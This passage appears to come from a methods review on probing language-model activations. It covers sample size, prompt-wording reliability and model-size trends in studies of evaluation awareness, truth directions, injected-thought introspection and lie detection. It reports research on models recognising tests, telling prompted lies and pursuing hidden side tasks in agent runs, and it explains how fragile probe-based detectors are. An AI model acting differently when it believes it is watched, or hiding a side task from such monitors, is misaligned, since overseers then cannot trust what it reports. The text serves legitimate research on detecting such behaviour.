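The recommendations differ by a factor of 29 because the method divides by the square of a noisy estimate. Zhu and colleagues attribute the outlier to poorly trained probes. To check how many examples the comparison needed, they repeatedly drew samples from the test items and counted how often McNemar's test was significant. With 16,384 training and 4,096 test examples, power was above 80%. The recommended sizes were 10 to 280 times larger than that.

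The bound also rests on a miscount. Zhu and colleagues count $2^{32} \times (D+1)$ possible probes, but $D+1$ weights with $2^{32}$ possible values each give $(2^{32})^{D+1}$. In another of their comparisons, the pilot gap was 13 points and the recommended training set was about 22,000 examples. The correct count raises that to about 7.9 million, although 1,024 were enough in practice. The recommendations therefore carry no guarantee, and the theorem, correctly applied, gives sample sizes far too large to be useful for planning.

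The simulation they used as a check is more useful than the bound and doesn't depend on it. A researcher can draw samples of various sizes from her pilot results, run McNemar's test on each, and find the size at which 80% of the tests are significant. If her items come in groups, she should draw whole groups and use a test that accounts for the grouping. She should also plan for a smaller gap than the pilot showed, because researchers tend to follow up pilots that happened to turn out well. A very small gap may not be worth pursuing. On one task, Zhu and colleagues could not distinguish a linear probe from a multilayer one even with 16,384 test items, and they concluded that there was probably no difference.

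### What more data can't fix

These calculations cover only random error, and a larger sample doesn't remove a confound. If every test prompt has four lettered options and no ordinary prompt does, a probe that detects the options will score about the same on 100 prompts as on 10,000. Suppose this confound alone gives 75% accuracy. The 95% interval extends about 8.5 points either way with 100 independent test items, and about 0.85 points with 10,000. The larger study would give much stronger evidence that the probe beats chance, but the probe would still be detecting the layout. Braun similarly argues that no statistical procedure can repair a comparison between two sets if a reader could tell them apart from the text alone.

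Errors in the labels can have the same effect. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* originally used a keyword rule to classify how the model had responded to an altered reasoning step. The rule counted words such as "actually" as signs of self-correction, even when they came from the experimenters' alteration. The three-way probe reached 99.9% on these labels. After a judge model relabelled the ambiguous cases, the same kind of probe on the same activations reached 75.0%.

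## How many prompt wordings a comparison between models needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two models more strongly represents that it is being tested. She writes one sentence announcing an evaluation and one announcing ordinary use, puts each before the same 400 tasks, and computes a difference-in-means direction for each model. She has tested only one wording of each announcement, so if one model happens to react more strongly to those particular sentences, it will score higher no matter how many tasks she adds.

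Psychologists have the same problem with words. If an experimenter compares reading times for 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and her nouns happen to be easy to read, people will read the nouns faster however many people she tests. Her mistake is to analyse these words as if they were the only ones of interest (a fixed effect) but draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. Herbert H. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. To support her conclusion, she has to treat the words as a sample and count the variation between them as a source of error. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation between people or between words, but not both, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. *The generalizability crisis* argues that psychologists still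 model people as a sample but rarely do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites.

### Opposite trends from one method

Two studies disagree about whether evaluation awareness increases with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed 15 models ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the probe score, the distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at the best layer, rises with size as a power law. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, probed 11 models and found no power law. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, it rose, fell and partly recovered.

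In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël tested whether prompt wording could produce either trend. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that announce deployment, then paired every evaluation framing with every deployment framing, which gave 36 wordings. The task text was identical in all of them. For each wording, Noël computed a direction in each of four Qwen2.5 models and scored it by the same best-layer rule on the same 400 test prompts.

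These are the scores for three wordings of one evaluation framing, in which human supervisors watch a trial session. The last column gives the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A request from a live application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
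| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using only the first wording would have reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size, and one using only the third would have reported the opposite. Across all 36 wordings, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 and negative for 15. The smallest model had the highest score under 11 wordings, and the largest model did under 14.

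That range alone proves little, because correlations from four points are often extreme. If the scores were normally distributed and unrelated to size, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, and 36 independent ones would typically span about −0.95 to +0.95. The better evidence comes from a split-half test. Noël divided the test prompts into two halves, computed each wording's slope (the change in score with the logarithm of size) on each half, and repeated this for 20 random divisions. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776 across the 36 wordings. The standard adjustment for using only half the prompts at a time gives

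$$\frac{2 \times 0.776}{1 + 0.776} = 0.874.$$

A wording that gives a rising trend on one set of test prompts therefore tends to give one on another, so the choice of test prompts can't explain most of the differences in slope. The sign matched in only 70% of cases, because many slopes were close to zero. But both sets were run on the same four models, so the test doesn't show that a wording would produce the same trend in another model family.

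### What the directions share

The directions also depend on the wording. When Noël computed two directions from the same wording but different tasks, their cosine was 0.9995. For directions from two different wordings, the average cosine was 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees.

The first figure is high because each task appears in both conditions, so its contribution cancels in the subtraction. A direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set, so adding tasks to this design is almost pointless. The cosine between wordings was similarly low, at 0.35, when only the last token was used, so it probably wasn't low because the activations were averaged over all tokens, including the words of the framing.

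A cosine of 0.37 is still much higher than that of two random vectors, which in 1,000 dimensions is typically within 0.03 of zero. Noël estimates that 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all wordings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. The common part may represent being tested, but the framings also share other features. All three deployment framings in the table deny some form of grading, scoring or review, so a direction could partly reflect the difference between asserting something and denying it.

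Truth probes are also sensitive to prompt wording. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examines whether probes trained on arithmetic statements also work on factual ones. With no instruction in the prompt, probes from one arithmetic task transferred well, with a mean AUROC of 0.96, but those from a second task transferred only weakly. When the prompt included an instruction to assess whether the statement was true, the second task's probes also reached 0.96. For a third task, the result depended on the instruction. One template lowered the AUROC to 0.59 even on held-out statements from the probe's own task. A researcher who used only one template could have concluded that the model has a general truth direction or that it doesn't, depending on the template.

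### Calculating the number of wordings

Researchers can calculate how many wordings a comparison needs using generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological tests. When several graders mark several essays by each student in an exam, a strict grader lowers every mark equally, which leaves the ranking of the students intact. A grader who likes one student's style changes the ranking. Having the same grader mark more essays won't correct this, but adding graders will, because their preferences tend to average out. In a probe study, the models correspond to the students, the wordings to the graders, and the test items to the essays.

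For $k$ wordings and $n$ blocks of items, the reliability of the ranking is

$$E\rho^2(k,n) = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{res}^2}{kn}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the error variance, which comes from the particular wordings and items in the study. The reliability runs from 0 to 1, and researchers conventionally aim for 0.80. The other terms are:

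- $\sigma_m^2$, the between-model variance, measures how much the models differ in their average scores over all wordings and items.
- $\sigma_{mw}^2$, the model-by-wording variance, measures how much the differences between models change from one wording to another.
- $\sigma_{mi}^2$, the model-by-item variance, measures how much they change from one block of items to another.
- $\sigma_{res}^2$ is the remaining variance.

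The formula does not include the effect of a wording that raises every model's score equally. That effect matters for reporting a model's absolute level of awareness, and the corresponding coefficient for levels is lower.

Suppose the model-by-wording variance is twice the between-model variance. With unlimited items, the last two terms of $\Delta$ vanish and the reliability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2/k} = \frac{k}{k+2}.$$

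One wording gives 0.33, four give 0.67 and eight give 0.80. A study with one wording can't exceed 0.33 even with a million items.

Noël measured a much worse ratio in the four Qwen2.5 models. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The reliability was 0.018 with one wording and one block of items, and unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021. By the formula, the model-by-wording variance is therefore $1/0.021 - 1$, or about 47, times the between-model variance. The model-by-item variance was 13.4 times smaller than the model-by-wording variance, or about 3.5 times the between-model variance.

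With unlimited wordings and Noël's four blocks of items, the item term is still $3.5/4$, or about 0.87, so the reliability levels off near $1/1.87$. Noël's own calculation gives a limit of 0.541, so adding wordings can't raise it to 0.80 with that many items. More items would raise the limit, but even with unlimited items, a reliability of 0.80 would take $47/0.25$, or nearly 190 wordings.

Noël's recommendation of about nine wordings depends on the models differing as much as Manek's published scores suggest. Manek's scores for these four models span 0.102, while Noël's scores, averaged over the 36 wordings, span 0.023. Variance scales with the square of the span, so using Manek's scores makes the between-model variance about 20 times larger and reduces the number of wordings needed from 190 to nine or ten. However, Manek's scores come from one set of prompts, so their spread includes the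 variation between wordings that the calculation is meant to average out. For Qwen2.5, nine is therefore best read as a minimum.

Researchers should also count framings, because 36 wordings built from six framings of each of two kinds are no more independent than paraphrases of one question. Treating the wordings as 36 separate draws raised the estimated reliability of Noël's full design from 0.257 to 0.629. When Noël analysed the two kinds of framing separately, the number required rose to 56 evaluation framings.

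Noël later repeated the experiment on two other model families using the same 36 wordings. The last column gives the reliability of a single wording, recalculated in the same way for each family, so the value for Qwen2.5 is 0.012 instead of 0.018.

| Family | Sizes tested | Range of correlations with size | Positive correlations | Share of variance due to model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
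| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

For OLMo-2, the formula gives ten wordings using the measured variances, without the generous assumption. The number needed evidently depends on the models, so researchers should estimate the variances in a pilot instead of copying a figure from another study.

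To compare just two models, a researcher can use a simpler test: score both models under every wording and count how often the first one wins. If the models were equally good, each would win a given wording with probability ½, so the chance that one of them wins all $k$ independent wordings is $2 \times (1/2)^k$, which is 0.0625 for five wordings and 0.031 for six. She therefore needs at least six wordings to pass a two-sided 5% test, and with exactly six, the same model must win every one.

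Choices other than wording can also reverse a result. Noël tried 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers to search and which tokens to leave out of the average. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other source. At one point, a change in the invisible characters that end each line of the prompt file reversed the sign of a main result. Chaudhary and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B scored considerably higher with its default chat template than with either of two alternatives.

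### What remains of the published trends

Noël could reanalyse both studies because their researchers had released detailed data. The trend in Chaudhary and colleagues' data remained after the one correction Noël could apply. Larger models tend to have more layers, so scoring each model by its best layer gives larger ones more chances of a high score by luck. Noël estimated and subtracted this advantage, which lowered the correlation between score and size from 0.600 to 0.561. Testing the trend under other wordings would have required running all 15 models again.

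The trend has other weaknesses. The distance between an AUROC and 0.5 cannot exceed 0.5, so no rising power law can continue indefinitely. Chaudhary and colleagues also excluded the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, because they might have seen benchmark data during training. Noël points out that contamination is a property of the model, so its effect should appear under any wording. In Noël's Qwen2.5 data, the small models outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 wordings. This doesn't rule out contamination, but it makes high scores in small Qwen models poor evidence for it.

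Manek's main finding was that the best layer for the probe moved from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones. It was 97% of the way through Qwen2.5-3B but 2% of the way through the 14-billion-parameter version. Noël found that the method cannot locate the best layer precisely enough to support this. If the AUROC is 0.75 at layer 2 and 0.74 at layer 30, replacing a few items can move the peak by 28 layers while barely changing its height. When Noël resampled the items, the peak moved across 26% of the network in the median model and 83% in the worst case.

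Nayan and colleagues used a subset of the same test items, and their results show the same instability in one model. Their best layers agree closely with Manek's for both sizes of Llama 3.2 and for the smallest Gemma 2. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, however, their best layer was layer 4 of 41, while Manek's was 98% of the way through the model. The depth of the best layer may still change with model size, but these results aren't enough to establish that.

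Noël attributes the two studies' disagreement over the sign of the trend to wording, but the evidence does not establish that cause. Both studies appear to have built their directions from the same 203 contrastive prompts, written by other researchers, but they tested different models and may have formatted the prompts differently. Noël's experiment shows only that a different wording could have reversed a trend like theirs.

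Each of those 203 prompts also asks a different question, so the set is less like a single wording than Noël's framings are. In Manek's released version, the direction from one question had a cosine similarity of 0.138 with the direction from the full set, while the directions from two halves of the set had a cosine similarity of 0.931 with each other. Averaging over many questions therefore removed much of the dependence on any one of them. Noël's variances may exaggerate how much results from this set would change with rewording. However, the questions share a format and a style, so they don't represent every way of announcing a test.

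### Low reliability with accurate measurements

Reliability can be near zero even with good measurements if the models barely differ, and the four Qwen2.5 models may represent evaluation to a similar degree. In Noël's data, reliability depended strongly on which models were compared. For seven models from three families, the reliability of comparing families with one wording was 0.00002. Adding a fourth family, SmolLM2, raised it to 0.640 with the same wordings. Noël rejects the higher figure because the SmolLM2 models all have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the new family differed from the others in size.

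The test set and scoring rule may also hide differences between models. Word counts alone can separate the 400 test prompts almost perfectly, and directions without any relevant content score nearly as well as the published ones. If the score mostly reflects the format of the prompts, it won't vary much with awareness under any wording. With a better test set, differences between models might account for a larger share of the variance.

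All the wordings came from one researcher, who designed them to differ. Less varied wordings would probably have produced more similar correlations. Noël replies that both published correlations fall inside the range that the 36 wordings produced, but that range runs from −0.988 to +0.939, which covers nearly every possible correlation. How varied the wordings should be depends on the claim. A researcher comparing models on formal benchmark instructions can sample only those, while one making a claim about evaluation awareness in general needs wordings as varied as the ways a model might learn that it is being tested.

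The variance analysis also measures differences between models, not whether any one of them has the state. If all four Qwen2.5 models represented evaluation equally well, the between-model variance would be zero, and so would the reliability. To test a single model, a researcher can compute the direction from some wordings and score it on others that share neither of their framings. If the direction separates the conditions under each new wording, the result doesn't depend on the original wordings, even if the same wordings are useless for ranking that model against another.

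## What tests on larger models add

A small model may lack the ability that a state depends on, in which case a chance-level probe score is weak evidence about larger models. A larger model may also represent a concept more abstractly, so that one direction works across many topics. But a probe can score higher on a larger model for other reasons, the simplest being that the model has learned more of the facts in the test set.

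### How much the model knows

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured what a model knew before interpreting its probe scores. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed 64 of 200 prompts (32%) from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. A linear probe for truth had an AUROC of 0.854 on CounterFact and 0.989 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could reproduce.

Ignorance alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a probe perfectly separates true from false statements about facts the model knows, and gives all other statements the same middling score. A true statement then fails to outscore a false one only when the model knows neither fact, and such ties count as half. If the model knows a fraction $k$ of the facts,

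$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{(1-k)^2}{2}.$$

The predicted score is 0.77 at a know-rate of 32% and 0.98 at 80%, so a larger model could raise the score by 0.21 without representing truth any differently. The measured score of 0.854 is above 0.77, perhaps because a model can recognise facts that it fails to produce within Vicidomini's limit of eight tokens. The two sets of statements also differ in subject matter, so splitting CounterFact itself into known and unknown facts would be a cleaner test.

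A model may also memorise facts before it develops a linear representation of truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The network memorised facts within a few steps. True and false statements became linearly separable only much later, which improved its predictions of later tokens. The experiment varied training time in a toy model, not size, but it shows one way a model could pass a knowledge test without having a truth direction that a probe could detect.

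### Truth in three sizes of LLaMA-2

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark argued that a general representation of truth emerges as models grow. They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (trained weights) on statements simple enough that the models very likely understood them. Each dataset used one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y". Some datasets contained negated statements or pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or".

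They chose which token to probe by experiment. They copied single activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, and measured how far this moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Activations at the statement's last word and its full stop had a large effect, so they probed the activations at the full stop.

Activations for the number comparisons changed most visibly with model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". A model that represented only whether the first number is bigger would produce this pattern, because the first number is bigger in true "larger than" statements and in false "smaller than" ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements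 in both datasets separated along a common direction, as they would if the model represented truth.

A similar sequence occurred inside a single model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, then in perpendicular directions, and in the same direction in later layers. A researcher who reads one layer per model could therefore mistake a difference in depth for a difference in size. Marks and Tegmark report that their main patterns held across a wide range of middle layers, so this mistake is less likely in their own comparison. The read position further complicates comparisons, because the largest model gathered information at the full stop for statements about cities but not for translations.

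Probes also transferred better in the two larger models. Those trained on both kinds of number comparison classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. To check whether the probes detected only plausible text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to separate likely from unlikely text. On some datasets, these were worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones, especially where true statements tend to be unlikely text, as negated ones often are.

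To test whether the model uses the directions that probes find, researchers added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. A score of 0 means that the model's answer did not change, and a score of 1 means that it judged altered false statements true as confidently as it did unaltered true ones, or the reverse.

| Training statements | Probe | False to true, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 13B | True to false, 70B |
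|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Both number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| Both number comparisons | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.03 |

The effect grew several-fold as model size increased when the probe was logistic regression, but it didn't grow when the probe was the difference-in-means direction from the city statements. A researcher who used only one of these probes could have concluded either that the larger model relies much more on a truth direction or that size makes no difference.

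### Later work on truth directions

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports consistent truth directions only in capable models. In those models, probes trained on simple statements transferred to logical transformations and question answering. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

Other papers dispute how general the directions are. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) argues that earlier researchers, including Marks and Tegmark, trained each probe on one or a few datasets, so the probes may have learned spurious features. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task generally failed on others and that the directions for different tasks were largely perpendicular. Part of this disagreement is about what "truth" covers. Marks and Tegmark studied statements of fact and excluded the correctness of answers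 to questions, so a direction could work for all their statements without showing whether a model's answer is right.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that their performance varies with task difficulty. An apparent effect of model size may therefore depend on the tasks and layers a researcher picks.

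The result may also depend on the training statements. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini computed a truth direction from affirmative statements. It had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones. A direction computed from both kinds of statement reached 0.954 on the negated facts. A researcher with only the first direction might have concluded that the model was too small to represent the truth of negated statements.

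### From format to context

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) argue that small models recognise tests by their format and that larger ones increasingly use context. They asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to reason step by step about whether a text came from an evaluation or from real use. A judge model then categorised each explanation. The table combines two of these categories, test-like formatting and artificial-looking details such as placeholder names.

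| Model | Format or artificial details | Reasoning about the text's purpose | Recognising a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 19.5% | 17.5% |

The shift is large, but even in Phi-3 Medium most explanations cited surface features. Nearly half of the rise in the other two categories came from models recognising a known benchmark, which relies more on memory than on understanding context. The models were also prompted to give "specific structural or semantic evidence", and structure may be easier for a small model to describe. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that the explanations may not reflect how the models reach their answers.

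The other main evidence is token attribution, which estimates how much each input token contributes to the model's preference for "Evaluation" over "Deployment". The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of total attribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. This is consistent with the larger model relying less on a few telltale tokens, but the comparison covers only two models, and a model that relied on many superficial cues could show the same pattern.

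The probes add little support for a shift from format to context. Their highest AUROC at any layer was between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on the model, and scores jumped between neighbouring layers. In Gemma 3 12B, the AUROC was 0.79 at layer 16 and 0.46 at layer 17. The evidence for the shift therefore comes mainly from the models' written reasoning. If the shift also occurs in their internal states, a single probe score would measure different things in small and large models. That would be another problem for the trends with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek reported, which also depend on wording.

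### Control and introspection without a clear size trend

Some internal effects appear even in very small models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested Anthropic's Claude models by instructing each to write out a sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not thinking about it. In every model tested, activations on the sentence matched a vector for that word more closely under the "think" instruction.

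Researchers who repeated this experiment and posted their results on an online forum found the same gap in 14 open-weight models. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families and had 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. To compare sizes, the researchers divided each word's gap by its variation across sentences. They also searched the same 19 relative depths in every model, so deeper models had no extra chances of a high peak. They saw no clear trend with size in Qwen3 or Gemma 3, but had too few models per family to rule one out. They suspect the gap comes from a simple attention mechanism that marks the sentence as relevant to the word, which would not need a large model.

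Whether the word's trace lasts to the final layer may depend on model size. The trace tended to fade by that layer in the two largest Qwen3 models, as it did in newer Claude models, but it often persisted in smaller Qwen3 models. Someone who read only the final layer could have concluded that the effect shrinks with size.

The Anthropic study also tested introspection by adding a concept's vector to a model's activations and asking whether the model detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

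Among the other Claude models, success did not closely follow capability. Base models, which have had no post-training to make them into assistants, succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms. According to the study, its models differ in many uncontrolled ways.

In a separate replication attempt, an independent researcher found no successes in 400 injection trials on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and no false alarms in 80 controls. At low injection strengths the model wrote coherently but did not name the injected concept, and at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsensical text. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability depends on Anthropic's post-training at the scale of its largest models.

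That null result is weaker evidence than 400 trials would suggest, because the trials covered only two concepts. Suppose a model can detect one concept in five, and detects those concepts every time. The probability that it would detect neither of the two tested concepts is $0.8^2$, or 64%, however often the researcher repeated them. With 50 concepts, the number in the Anthropic study's main comparison, the probability of detecting none would be about 1 in 70,000. The researcher also ran a compressed version of the model to save money, and compression may have disturbed the effect.

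Even a firm null result would apply only to what Llama reports, because its activations could contain information that it doesn't report. In the injected-pain study, for example, a probe could detect the vector just before models failed to report it. Still, the replication makes it unlikely that a very large parameter count alone is enough to produce the reports seen in Claude.

### Lie detection from 2 billion to a trillion parameters

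Hollinsworth and colleagues found a clearer improvement with size when they trained probes on FIBS for nine open-weight models. In their main agent test, a model works on a task with software tools and, in some runs, also follows an instruction to pursue a hidden side task. Every type of probe did far worse at identifying the side-task actions in the smallest Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models than in larger models from the same families.

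The four types of probe scored within 0.05 of each other on every larger model except Kimi K3. On Kimi K3, an average of single-layer linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89, while two designs that combine information across layers and tokens reached 0.98. A comparison of model sizes that used only linear probes would have underestimated how much of the distinction Kimi K3's activations contain.

Rewording the question that researchers asked the model after each action changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 in Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 in Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. A poorly chosen question could therefore lower only the small model's score and exaggerate the benefit of size.

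Another test first checked what each model believed by keeping only multiple-choice questions that the model answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers then used a hint to pressure the model into changing its answer, and the probe had to detect whether the final answer matched the earlier belief. The probe still did worst on the two models with the fewest active parameters (the weights used for any one token), and ignorance is a less likely explanation here than in the CounterFact example. Probe scores were higher on the larger models. However, from Qwen3.5-9B upwards, the model's own tendency to admit to a false answer was also a nearly perfect indicator, so the probe could add little to this output baseline.

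Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used prompted lies and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Each detector's balanced accuracy rose with a general index of model capability, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71.

Two of the four detectors, the judge of written reasoning and the classifier based on output probabilities, don't use activations. Perhaps more capable models are more consistent in following an instruction to lie, which would help every detector. The trained model organisms were all built on models with 27 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether their lies also become easier to detect as models get larger.

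### What larger models cost

Larger models usually have wider activations (8,192 entries in Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 2,048 in Llama 3.2 1B), so a linear probe can more easily fit a small training set by chance. A probe trained on the same number of examples may therefore find a noisier direction and understate what the larger model represents.

Models from different families also differ in training data, tokenizers and post-training. Vicidomini counted 36% of the CounterFact prompts as known for Llama-3.2-1B, a higher share than for the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, but warns against comparing these rates because families also complete sentences in different styles. Post-training can change a result even when size stays the same. In the Tulu 3 models, training on human or automated preferences reduced the gap between "think" and "don't think" at both sizes tested.

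Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models, so while Anthropic can repeat its introspection experiments on Claude, independent researchers have to use the nearest open-weight substitute. These researchers can't tell how close Llama-3.1-405B is to Claude in size, because Anthropic doesn't disclose its models' parameter counts.

### A fairer comparison of sizes

To test whether larger models more strongly represent that they are being tested, a researcher should start with several sizes from one family. A quantity unrelated to size has a probability of $2/n!$ of rising or falling steadily across $n$ models. This probability is one in three for three models, one in 12 for four and one in 60 for five, so a steady trend needs at least five sizes to pass a two-sided 5% test. Vicidomini interpreted a pattern in four models as an effect of scale, but the pattern no longer followed parameter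 count when the comparison included ten models.

The researcher should then ask each model, in a separate run, which prompts are tests. Larger models may score higher simply because they recognise more tests, and comparing scores only on the prompts that every model classifies correctly reduces this advantage. These prompts will tend to be easy ones whose layout reveals the answer, so she has to rerun the text-only baseline on them.

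A researcher can give every probe the same number of inputs by using principal component analysis to reduce each model's activations to, for example, 256 dimensions, fitting the reduction on training data only. The 256 components may retain more of the relevant information in one model than in another. Repeating the analysis with 1,024 components would show whether the ranking depends on the number chosen.

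The tasks, wordings, number of training examples, read position and number of layers searched should also stay the same across model sizes. The text-only baseline then has the same score for every model. If the probe's margin over this baseline grows with model size, the larger models may represent the state more clearly, or a confound such as layout may be easier to read from their activations. A test set that crosses layout with context can separate these explanations. The output baseline and the content-free directions depend on the model, so the researcher has to recompute both for each size.

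Researchers should repeat the comparison between model sizes in a second model family, and compare the trends within each family rather than raw scores between families. If the trend appears in only one family, that family's training may be the cause. Where developers have released checkpoints from before and after post-training, researchers can measure how much post-training changes the score at a fixed size. They should treat any difference between sizes that is smaller than this change with caution.
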